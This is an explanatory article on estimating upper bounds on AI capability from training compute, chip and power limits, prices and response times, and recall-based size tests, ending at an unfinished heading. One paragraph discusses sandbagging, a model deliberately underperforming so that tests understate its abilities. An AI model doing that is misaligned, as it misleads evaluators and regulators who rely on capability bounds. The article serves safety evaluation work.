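# Estimating upper bounds on what an AI system can do from its resource use and deployment

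## What an upper bound on AI capability claims

An upper bound on the capability of an AI system is a claim that the system's performance on a task will not exceed a stated level, with a stated probability and under stated conditions. A lower bound is a level that somebody has observed the system reach. Developers use upper bounds when they argue that a model is safe to release because nobody could do serious harm with it. A regulator who imposes duties only on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute assumes an upper bound on the capability of all models below that threshold.

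### Basic terms

Most of the systems in question are large language models or programs that contain one. A language model is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next.

Developers make a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes. During pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust its parameters to reduce its errors. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model by training it further on selected examples or by rewarding good outputs and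 penalising bad ones. Inference is running the finished model. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it, per answer or in total.

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates training compute to model performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes that relation as smooth and predictable for a model's error in predicting text, but less so for its scores on particular tasks.

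Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a system after training. People may write better prompts, allow more inference compute, fine-tune the model (briefly train it further for one purpose) or put it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger training runs. A bound based only on training compute therefore leaves out more than it used to.

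### Capability as a maximum

The same model can earn very different scores on the same test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives an example from early 2025 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. The model solved about 33% of the tasks with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that a score alone is not enough to determine which of these is the model's capability, because anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has some theory of what being capable at a task means.

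People usually treat capability as a maximum, often without saying so. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) attributes to most practitioners the view that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the way of sampling answers. Failure under one set of conditions does not remove the ability, just as an expert on antique vases does not lose the expertise in a badly lit room.

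This can be written as a formula. Let E be the set of elicitation methods that a given group of people could have by a given date, b their budget, and S(e) the score to expect from the system under method e. Then

C = max S(e), over every method e in E that costs at most b.

The maximum is useful only if the claim states the budget and the date, because enough further training would turn almost any model into a different and better one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that after fine-tuning a model on a few well-chosen examples, researchers often cannot tell whether they revealed an ability or created it. An upper bound can leave that question open if it specifies how much training users may do, since they can reach the same performance in either case.

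### Why upper bounds need an argument

Suppose testers have tried ten methods and the best scored L. Apart from sampling error, C is at least L, because C is the maximum score over all methods in E. To show that C is at most u, the testers would need to show that no method in E scores above u, including methods nobody has tried. The difference between C and L is the elicitation gap. No test measures this gap directly, so an upper bound always requires an argument about how large it could be.

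A case from cybersecurity shows how large the gap between measured performance and actual capability can be. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. (A buffer overflow is a bug that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory.) Another team, Project Naptime, then built a new scaffold, with which the same model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in a single attempt and 100% in several. The original 5% was a correct lower bound on what the model could do, but as an estimate it was too low by a factor of twenty.

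Lower bounds also rest on assumptions, though weaker ones. A model can succeed at a task by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's correct answer is not evidence that it can add. In practice, a model can also answer test questions correctly because it has memorised them. Success on a benchmark is evidence of ability at real work only to the extent that the benchmark resembles that work.

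Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes an upper bound even harder to establish. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a proof that no behavioural test can distinguish a model that exactly imitates a weaker one from the weaker model itself, however hard the testers prompt it. The proof assumes perfect imitation and does not address whether a real model could compute it, so it describes a limit in principle. It is still a reason to seek evidence that does not depend on the system's cooperation, such as the amount of compute behind a model.

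Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. Yet they allow that evaluators could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the evaluators were better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, a condition they think current evaluations do not meet. Under that condition, testers need to cover only the methods those attackers could find, rather than every possible method, which is something they can hope to do. An unconditional bound on a capable system looks out of reach, but people can debate a more modest bound that states its conditions.

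### The parts of a usable claim

"GPT-4 Turbo cannot exploit memory bugs" is the sort of sentence that appears in discussions of AI risk. Here is a version of it that somebody could check, with figures chosen only for illustration: *Two experienced security researchers who reach GPT-4 Turbo through its public interface, spend at most three months and $20,000, and use any method public before 1 January 2025 will not get it to exploit more than 30% of the buffer-overflow cases in CyberSecEval 2 at one attempt per case. Probability: 90%.*

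| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-4 Turbo through its public interface, weights unchanged | Readers cannot tell whether a fine-tuned copy counts |
| Task | Buffer-overflow cases in CyberSecEval 2 | "Memory bugs" covers skills that the test never touches |
| Who is using it | Two experienced security researchers | A novice and a state agency get different results from one model |
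| Effort and budget | Three months, $20,000, one attempt per case | Retries alone took the score from 71% to 100% |
| Date | Methods public before 1 January 2025 | The claim covers every future invention |
| Performance level | At most 30% of cases | "Cannot" may mean never, seldom or unreliably |
| Probability | 90% | Nobody can score the claim or combine it with others |

The rewritten claim is false if Project Naptime's work took no more than the stated effort. Being testable in this way makes it better than the vague sentence, whose defenders could always reply that they had meant GPT-4 Turbo without special software.

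An upper bound on capability depends on which users it covers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the labour available to testers and attackers. A red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers and outclasses the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, but it does not outclass the whole open-source community. A claim about the terrorists is therefore much easier to defend than a claim about everyone. If the worry is a system that acts on its own, a bound on what human users can do with it is of little help, because the system might use abilities that no human tester found.

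The date of a claim matters because new elicitation methods keep appearing. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after their release. If a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy can try each new method on it. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and issue an updated claim with a new date.

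A worry such as "helps attackers" describes a task too broad for any single test. The usual remedy is to break the claim into narrower ones until each can be checked directly against evidence, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) does for cyberattacks. The right performance level depends on the harm, since 30% reliability is harmless for some abilities while a single success is too many for others.

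### Four things that people call an upper bound

Much confusion comes from the use of one phrase for claims of very different strength.

A hard resource limit follows from arithmetic or design. Hardware that produces 1,000 tokens a second cannot write more than 86.4 million tokens in a day, whatever the prompt. For design, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text model whose architecture and training data are enough to conclude that it cannot process audio. Such limits are nearly certain but usually loose, and a limit on a model may not apply to a system that includes it. GPT-2 inside a scaffold with transcription software would respond to speech.

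A high quantile of observed scores describes what the best of many existing models achieve. Zhang and colleagues estimate the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores as a function of their base models' pre-training compute, and call this curve a capability boundary. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 0.54 on the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark. Because the curve is a 98th percentile, about 2% of models should score above it. Zhang and colleagues add that the true boundary could be higher if a better model family or training recipe is scarce in their data.

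The upper end of a confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in a test. If GPT-4 Turbo's 5% had come from 5 successes in 100 cases, a standard 95% interval would reach to about 11%. That interval estimates how the model would do on more cases of the same sort *with the same scaffold*, so a result of 71% with another scaffold does not contradict it. Treating the 11% as a ceiling on capability is perhaps the most common mistake in this area.

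Expert judgement can draw on evidence that no dataset contains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists tasks that most experts think general-purpose AI cannot perform, including independent work on projects lasting several days and useful household robotics. The list does not specify a budget, a user or a probability, and it is based on evidence published before December 2025. It records expert opinion at that time but cannot be used to estimate how often such opinion turns out to be wrong.

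Some writers also use "upper bound" for the best result that determined testers can get. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses it to mean the most that agents can achieve, as opposed to their average, and recommends human help when an agent runs into a broken website or a CAPTCHA. This is good elicitation practice, but the result is an observed performance, so it is a lower bound on capability, though a higher one than a routine benchmark would give.

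### Who needs a bound, and what errors cost

Developers need an upper bound on a system's capability when they decide whether to release it. In the literature on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), such a bound takes the form of an inability argument. The standard version, as *Safety Cases* (2024) lays it out, lists ways to cause harm, identifies easier stand-in tasks, and shows that the system fails those tasks even after fine-tuning. The whole argument depends on its last premise, that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) observes that developers arguably already make inability arguments in the documents they publish with new models.

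If a developer's upper bound is too low, it may release a system that users later use to cause harm, and it cannot recall the system if the weights are public. If the bound is too high, the developer may hold back a useful product or add safeguards it did not need. Several developers accepted the second risk in 2025. They added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, and they did not have to show that the models would help.

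Regulators face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. Regulators who base a threshold on a bound will exempt dangerous systems if the bound is too low and put duties on harmless ones if it is too high.

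For forecasters, bounds that are too low and too high are closer to equally harmful. A low bound leads to surprise, and a very high one, such as a score of 100%, is uninformative because no model can exceed it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* deals with this by publishing two forecasts, a conservative one that uses the same simple scaffold throughout and another that includes the best public scaffolds. The probability attached to a bound should reflect the consequences of getting it wrong. Ninety per cent may be enough for a forecast, but a one-in-ten chance of being wrong is hard to defend before an irreversible release of a model that could help with weapons.

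An estimator starts with the system's resources, which are its size and the compute used to train it, and uses other models' results to estimate the highest score to expect from a system with those resources. The next step is to add allowances for better training methods than those models used and for elicitation that nobody has tried yet. Direct tests of the system can raise the lower bound, but they tighten the upper bound only to the extent that the testers' effort matches that of the users in the claim. The estimator then adds evidence from deployment, which covers how much use the available hardware can support and what users have achieved so far. Finally, the estimator combines all this into one claim with its seven parts filled in, and checks the claim by counting how many later results exceed it.

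## Estimating a system's training compute and size

Estimates of the upper bound on a model's capability usually start from two numbers, the FLOP used to train it and its parameter count. Some developers publish enough to calculate both. The companies behind the most capable models mostly keep them secret, so outsiders have to estimate them from chips, prices, response times or the model's own answers. An upper bound requires the highest plausible value of each number, but some of these methods can give only the lowest.

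### Counting operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, sets out two main ways to estimate training compute. The one it prefers counts the arithmetic that training requires. To process one token, a network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

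training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token that the model sees in three rounds of training counts three times.

The original Transformer, the 2017 translation model from which today's language models descend, is a convenient example because its developers published all the figures. It had 213 million parameters, and they trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, for a total of 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2.13 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^9) ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated the compute layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in embedding tables, where the model looks up a list of numbers for each token without doing any multiplication. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables are a tiny share of the total, so counting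 them barely changes the estimate.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are not used for any given token. The formula counts only the parameters that are used, called active parameters. For example, if a hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 times too high.

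### Counting chips and hours

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is the FLOP per second that the manufacturer states for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs.

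"Attention Is All You Need" reports training the Transformer for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips, each with a speed of about 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, training took 8 × (9.5 × 10^12) × 0.3 × 302,400 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP, which is almost exactly the layer-by-layer count. At 50%, it would be 1.1 × 10^19. For this model, the two methods agree to within a factor of about 1.6, and they differ entirely because the utilisation is unknown.

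Developers sometimes disclose only hardware figures. ImageGPT's developers reported that training the largest version of the 2020 image-generating model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI had to guess the number format, because chips run faster when they store numbers in fewer bits. It assumed 16 bits, which gives the V100 a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. It also assumed 30% utilisation, and so estimated the total at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions could change the result by a factor of four.

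Epoch AI grades each compute estimate in its database by how far off it might be, with three grades for 90% intervals that reach a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in either direction. An estimate still gets the best grade if only the hardware utilisation is unknown. GPT-4 gets the worst because outsiders know its hardware and training time only from second-hand reports. An upper bound should use the top of the interval. For a central estimate of 10^25 FLOP with the middle grade, that is 10^26 FLOP, with about a 5% chance that the true figure is higher.

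When a developer reveals nothing about architecture or hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would produce this model's scores. Epoch AI says that analyses of how scores depend on compute should exclude these estimates. An upper bound on a model's scores should exclude them for the same reason. The compute figure was derived from those scores, so using it to bound them would be circular.

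### How much compute a cluster can deliver

With the hardware formula, an outsider can put a ceiling on training runs that nobody has described. Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Running them at 40% utilisation for 90 days gives

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is a fair central estimate of what the cluster could do. To turn it into an upper bound, the estimator has to raise each factor towards its highest possible value. At 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches, the figure would be 7.8 × 10^26. A lower-precision number format raises the peak speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the H800, a close relative of the H100, in a 16-bit format and 1.5 × 10^15 in an 8-bit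 one. The run may also last longer than 90 days. An estimator who allows for 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation and 180 days gets about 1.2 × 10^27, nearly four times the first figure.

Outsiders seldom know how many chips a site has, but they may know how much electricity it can draw. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power by multiplying each chip's rated power by 1.82, to include the rest of the server, and by 1.08, for cooling and other losses. By this estimate, an H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1,400 watts, and 100,000 of them need close to 140 megawatts. A 70-megawatt site can therefore run only about 50,000 H100s.

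A budget also limits training compute. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on one H800 costs between $1.50 and $3.00. The 90-day run above takes 216 million chip-hours, so it would cost between about $320 million and $650 million. The two researchers with $20,000 described earlier could rent about 13,000 chip-hours at the lower price. If they had a model's weights, they could fine-tune it with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used in the 90-day run. However, even a little fine-tuning can change what a model does.

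A ceiling on training FLOP limits the product of active parameters and training tokens, but the developer chooses how to divide the compute between them. With 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it could train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on about 52 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion on about 520 trillion. The ceiling doesn't limit the total size of a mixture of experts, because inactive parameters add no arithmetic. To bound total size, the estimator would have to use the chips' memory capacity.

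### What the figure leaves out

A published figure for training compute normally covers the compute used to make one model, and sometimes only its pre-training. In Epoch AI's database, for instance, the figure includes the compute used to train any pretrained base model the developer built on, while fine-tuning has its own column.

The compute used for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, is easy to undercount because the model has to write answers before the developer can train it on them. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer discards nine tenths of what the model writes, the model writes ten tokens for every one kept. Writing those ten takes 20 FLOP per parameter and training on the one kept takes 6, but the standard formula counts only the 6. An estimate based on chips and hours includes the writing, but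 the usual utilisation figure is too high for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume a much lower value than for pre-training because so much of the work is inference.

Synthetic data raises the same problem. Erdil (2024) points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that a developer can use one model to generate training text for the next, and can spend as much compute as it likes on each token. The formula counts a token that took an hour of computation the same as one copied from a web page. In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, the count for the small model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. Anyone giving a bound for such a model should state whether the compute figure includes the teacher's.

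Developers also use compute for experiments before the final training run. Until 2026, the only estimate of these experiments' share of compute was for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released, allowing three months between spending and release.

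| Company | Research compute spending | Share that went on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and unreleased models. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, for which Denain and Wu give a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%. They also stress that they measured dollars rather than FLOP. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

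Compute spent on experiments is not part of the finished model's training compute. Experiments help the developer choose a training recipe, which improves the results of a final run of the same size. They still matter to an estimator who knows a developer's total compute and wants an upper bound on its largest run. The cautious assumption is that all of the compute went into one model. If the shares in the table are typical, that bound is four to ten times too high, at least when measured in spending. The estimator could lower it by assuming that at most, say, half of the total went into one run, but data from three companies is weak evidence about a fourth.

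### Size from price and speed

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a closed model's size from its price and how fast it responds. Erdil's December 2024 estimate of GPT-4o's size is now outdated, but it shows each step of the reasoning.

He began with speed and price, which any customer could see. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second per user and charged $10 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. GPT-4o was therefore probably much smaller than GPT-4.

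To estimate how much smaller the model was, Erdil assumed that an hour on an H200, a later Nvidia chip, cost $3. At $10 per million tokens, each chip then has to produce at least 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second, for OpenAI to break even. If half of the price is profit, each chip has to produce 167 tokens a second.

The last step is to get from tokens to parameters. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's active weights from memory, so a larger model generates text more slowly. Batching, which uses each reading to serve many users at once, lowers the cost per user but makes each user wait longer. Each size of model therefore has its own curve of speed against cost. Epoch AI had privately modeled these curves for GPT-4, which Erdil assumed had 1.8 trillion parameters, and for hypothetical scaled-down versions of it. He looked for a version that could comfortably exceed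 100 tokens per second and still leave OpenAI a profit, and settled on one about an eighth of the size. He therefore estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, but said this "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

Profit is the hardest part to guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million tokens. Erdil thought a highly optimised service might just break even running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price, so with no markup Sonnet could have had 1.8 trillion parameters, the size he assumed for GPT-4. He assumed a substantial markup and guessed 400 billion. If the company quantises the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, the chips have less data to read, and a larger model can run at the same speed. Faster or cheaper chips also allow a larger model. The whole calculation depends on the assumed size of GPT-4, which OpenAI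 has never confirmed.

Response times can also indicate a model's size without any assumption about prices. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined response times with the output probabilities that some APIs return to estimate the parameter counts of open models above 3 billion parameters, with an average error of about 53%.

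Even a good estimate of a model's size doesn't determine its training compute, because the number of training tokens remains unknown. Erdil mentions Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which are the same size, though Meta used more compute for the later one by training it on more text. Companies had a strong motive to train models on more text after 2023, when demand for their products surged, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a large one with equal scores.

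### Size from rare facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its recall of obscure facts. A model can't work out by reasoning the year a small town in Maine was founded, so if it reliably answers such questions, it must have stored the answers. Earlier research suggests that networks store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The more obscure facts a model can recall, the more parameters it must have.

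Li's test consists of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The easiest tier includes questions like "What is the capital of Norway?" The hardest includes questions about which body of water a minor river in northern Russia flows into, or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. Six reference models of increasing strength define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth reference model answers it correctly and the third does not. None of the six models can answer the questions in the seventh tier.

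Li gave the test to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to the results:

A = 0.159 × log10(N) + 0.242,

where A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, and N is the number of parameters in billions. To estimate the size of a closed model, one solves for N. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log10(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67, and N is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion. Because N is an exponent away from the score, small errors grow: five percentage points more or less would double or halve the estimate.

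To test how well the line predicts size, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. The 90% interval extends a factor of about 3.2 either side of the estimate, which for GPT-5.5 gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Li acknowledges that the interval may be too narrow, because the line is fitted to only two models above 1 trillion parameters.

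The first version of the paper, published in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9 trillion parameters, a figure that spread quickly on social media. Two outside researchers then reran the code and found two faults. The first was in the scoring, which deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that guessed freely could end up with a negative score on the hard tiers. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so the same high score implied a larger model. The second fault was in the questions, 131 of which, out of 1,400, the researchers judged to be ambiguous or wrong, often because several people or places shared a name. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from roughly 0.26 to 8.3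 trillion. The researchers warned against taking 1.5 trillion as the true size and said the sixfold drop showed how much the result depends on choices in the method.

The author largely agreed in his reply. He tried various combinations of penalty, floor and calibration set, and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5. He conceded that he should have published a range, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

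The revised paper, which gives the 4.7 trillion estimate, drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can fall below zero and the floor has no effect. It also removes 89 faulty questions. Li defends the new rule because it leaves nothing to tune, which is reasonable but doesn't show that the estimate is right. In the revised paper's comparison of scoring rules, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion. Checking how well each rule fits the open models helps somewhat in choosing between them, since the rules that produce the lowest figures fit clearly worse. But several rules fit about equally well and still give different estimates for individual models. A heavier penalty raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that often declines to answer, from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion, and lowers it for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses.

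Refusals are a problem under the new rule too, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not know. Li's line gives an estimate of about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 236 billion for Opus 4.8, two versions later. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew hardly any more rare facts than older ones of the same size, and this result has survived both the criticism and the revision. The score rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), so the true change may well be zero. If knowledge per parameter had doubled every three and a half months, as other researchers have claimed for capability in general, the score would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.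 The two outside researchers tried to overturn the result with several other versions of the analysis and could not.

Reasoning is less closely tied to model size. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, open models of a given size gained about 2 percentage points a month. A limit on a model's size is therefore a fairly stable limit on how many obscure facts it can hold, but a poor guide to how well models of that size will reason a year later. Parameter count alone is not enough to bound what a system can do in mathematics or programming.

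Putting Li's estimates into the formula for training compute can also give too high a result for mixtures of experts. In these models, the score follows the total number of parameters more closely than the active number, presumably because facts are spread over all the experts, but the formula needs the active number. For the invented model from earlier, which had 25 times as many parameters as it used for each token, using the total would make the training compute estimate 25 times too high.

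### Size from memorised text

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) estimates lower bounds on model size instead of point estimates. The method uses 37 texts so widely copied that practically every language model has trained on them, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The tester gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and asks for the next word. Larger models have memorised more, so they get more words right. Because these texts are in practically every model's training data, differences in training data should matter less than they do for obscure facts. In support of this, Nikolić shows that largely the same texts are easier to continue across models, while the pattern is much less consistent for four obscure texts.

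Each model receives a score for each combination of text and fragment length. One calculation compresses these scores into a single index and relates it to model size, using 19 open dense models (those that are not mixtures of experts). When Nikolić left out each of these models in turn, every estimate fell within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore halves the estimate and treats the result as a lower bound.

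The other calculation compares the unknown model with each dense model by taking their average difference in accuracy on each of the 37 texts. If neither model had an advantage, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. If the unknown model is clearly more accurate, it is probably larger than the dense model. The largest dense model that it clearly outperforms gives a second lower bound, and Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds.

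He tried this on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and never got a bound above the true size, though with only 16 cases the real failure rate could still be as high as 17%. The bounds ranged from 11% of the true size (111 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion) to 86% (151 billion for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion).

Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 got a lower bound of 433 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 405 billion. The Sonnet figure partly reflects a limit of the method, because the largest dense models available for comparison have 405 billion parameters, and comparison with a dense model can't give a bound above that model's size. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all got 111 billion. This is compatible with Erdil's figure of 200 billion for GPT-4o. It is far below Li's central estimate of 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1, but doesn't contradict it,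 because it is only a lower bound.

The OpenAI figures don't support Nikolić's suggestion that the company has kept its models near a fixed size and improved them by other means. MiMo-V2-Pro got the same lower bound of 111 billion but is nine times larger than that. A low lower bound can come from a small model, or from a large one that memorised little of these texts or happens to be bad at the task.

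### Which estimates can support an upper bound

Recall tests share this limitation, since they can give a lower bound on a model's size but not an upper bound. A model that can recite a fact must have had room to store it, but one that cannot may have lacked the room, used it for something else, never encountered the fact in training, or declined to answer.

Using the top of Li's interval, 15.1 trillion parameters, as a ceiling for GPT-5.5 means assuming that its size and score are related in the same way as those of the open models in the sample. This assumption can fail. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but Li's line gives it about 18 billion. Even multiplying that estimate by 3.2 gives a ceiling of only 58 billion, roughly half the true size. A 90% interval should miss one model in ten, so a single miss is not surprising, but a developer that filters rare facts out of its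 training data, or trains its models to refuse more, could produce many such misses at once.

| Evidence | How it limits the true figure | What could make the true figure higher |
|---|---|---|
| Published parameters and tokens | Gives compute directly | Reinforcement learning, synthetic data, a teacher model |
| Chips, power or budget | Ceiling on compute | Rented or undisclosed chips, a longer run, a faster number format |
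| Price and speed | Rough ceiling on size, if the company covers its costs | Selling at a loss, better chips, quantisation |
| Rare facts | Floor under size | Refusals, training data with few rare facts |
| Memorised text | Floor under size | Weak recall of these texts, no larger model to compare with |

A model's price and speed can give an upper bound on its size if the estimator chooses assumptions that allow for the largest model: no markup, the best chips on the market and heavy quantisation. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming no markup was enough to raise the estimate from 400 billion parameters to as much as 1.8 trillion. The bound fails if the company sells below cost, which it may well do to attract customers.

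Hardware gives the firmest upper bound on training compute, because a model can't have used more FLOP than its developer's chips could perform, even if it refuses questions or sandbags. The bound can be too low only if the estimator has missed some resource, so most of the work is looking for missed resources. The developer may have rented chips from a cloud company or trained on the outputs of a rival's model that took far more compute to train than its own. It may also have started from someone else's open model, in which case the total has to include that model's training compute.

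The recall tests can check that work. Suppose an estimator concludes from a developer's known chips that its new model can have at most 200 billion parameters, but Nikolić's method gives a lower bound of 405 billion. One of the two bounds is wrong, and because Nikolić's method succeeded in all 16 of its trials, the list of chips is the first thing to re-examine.

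## From training compute to the highest attainable score

To turn a ceiling on training compute into a bound on capability, the estimator has to know the highest score a model trained with that much compute could get on a given test. No theory predicts this score, so researchers estimate it from a curve fitted to the scores of existing models. An upper bound requires a curve that runs along the top of the points, whereas most such curves run through the middle.

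### How far models with equal compute differ

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-option questions on academic and professional subjects, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Among models from ten major developers, after allowing for compute, release period and developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency still used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, the factor was 186.

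A factor of 41 in efficiency is easier to judge as a difference in scores. Mertens and colleagues find that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a score p, which are ln(p / (1 − p)). A factor of 41 is about 1.6 powers of ten, so it adds about 1.27. Suppose a typical model with a given amount of compute scores 40%, and the spread in log-odds is symmetric. Then one model in ten scores below about 26%, one in ten scores above about 56%, and half would exceed a bound set at the average.

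Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80–90% of the performance of the very best models to compute. That percentage describes how much of a top score comes from scale, not how closely compute predicts the next model's score, so it does not show that an average is good enough for the best models. Compute thresholds in regulation also depend on a bound for smaller models, where differences in efficiency matter most.

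### Observational scaling laws

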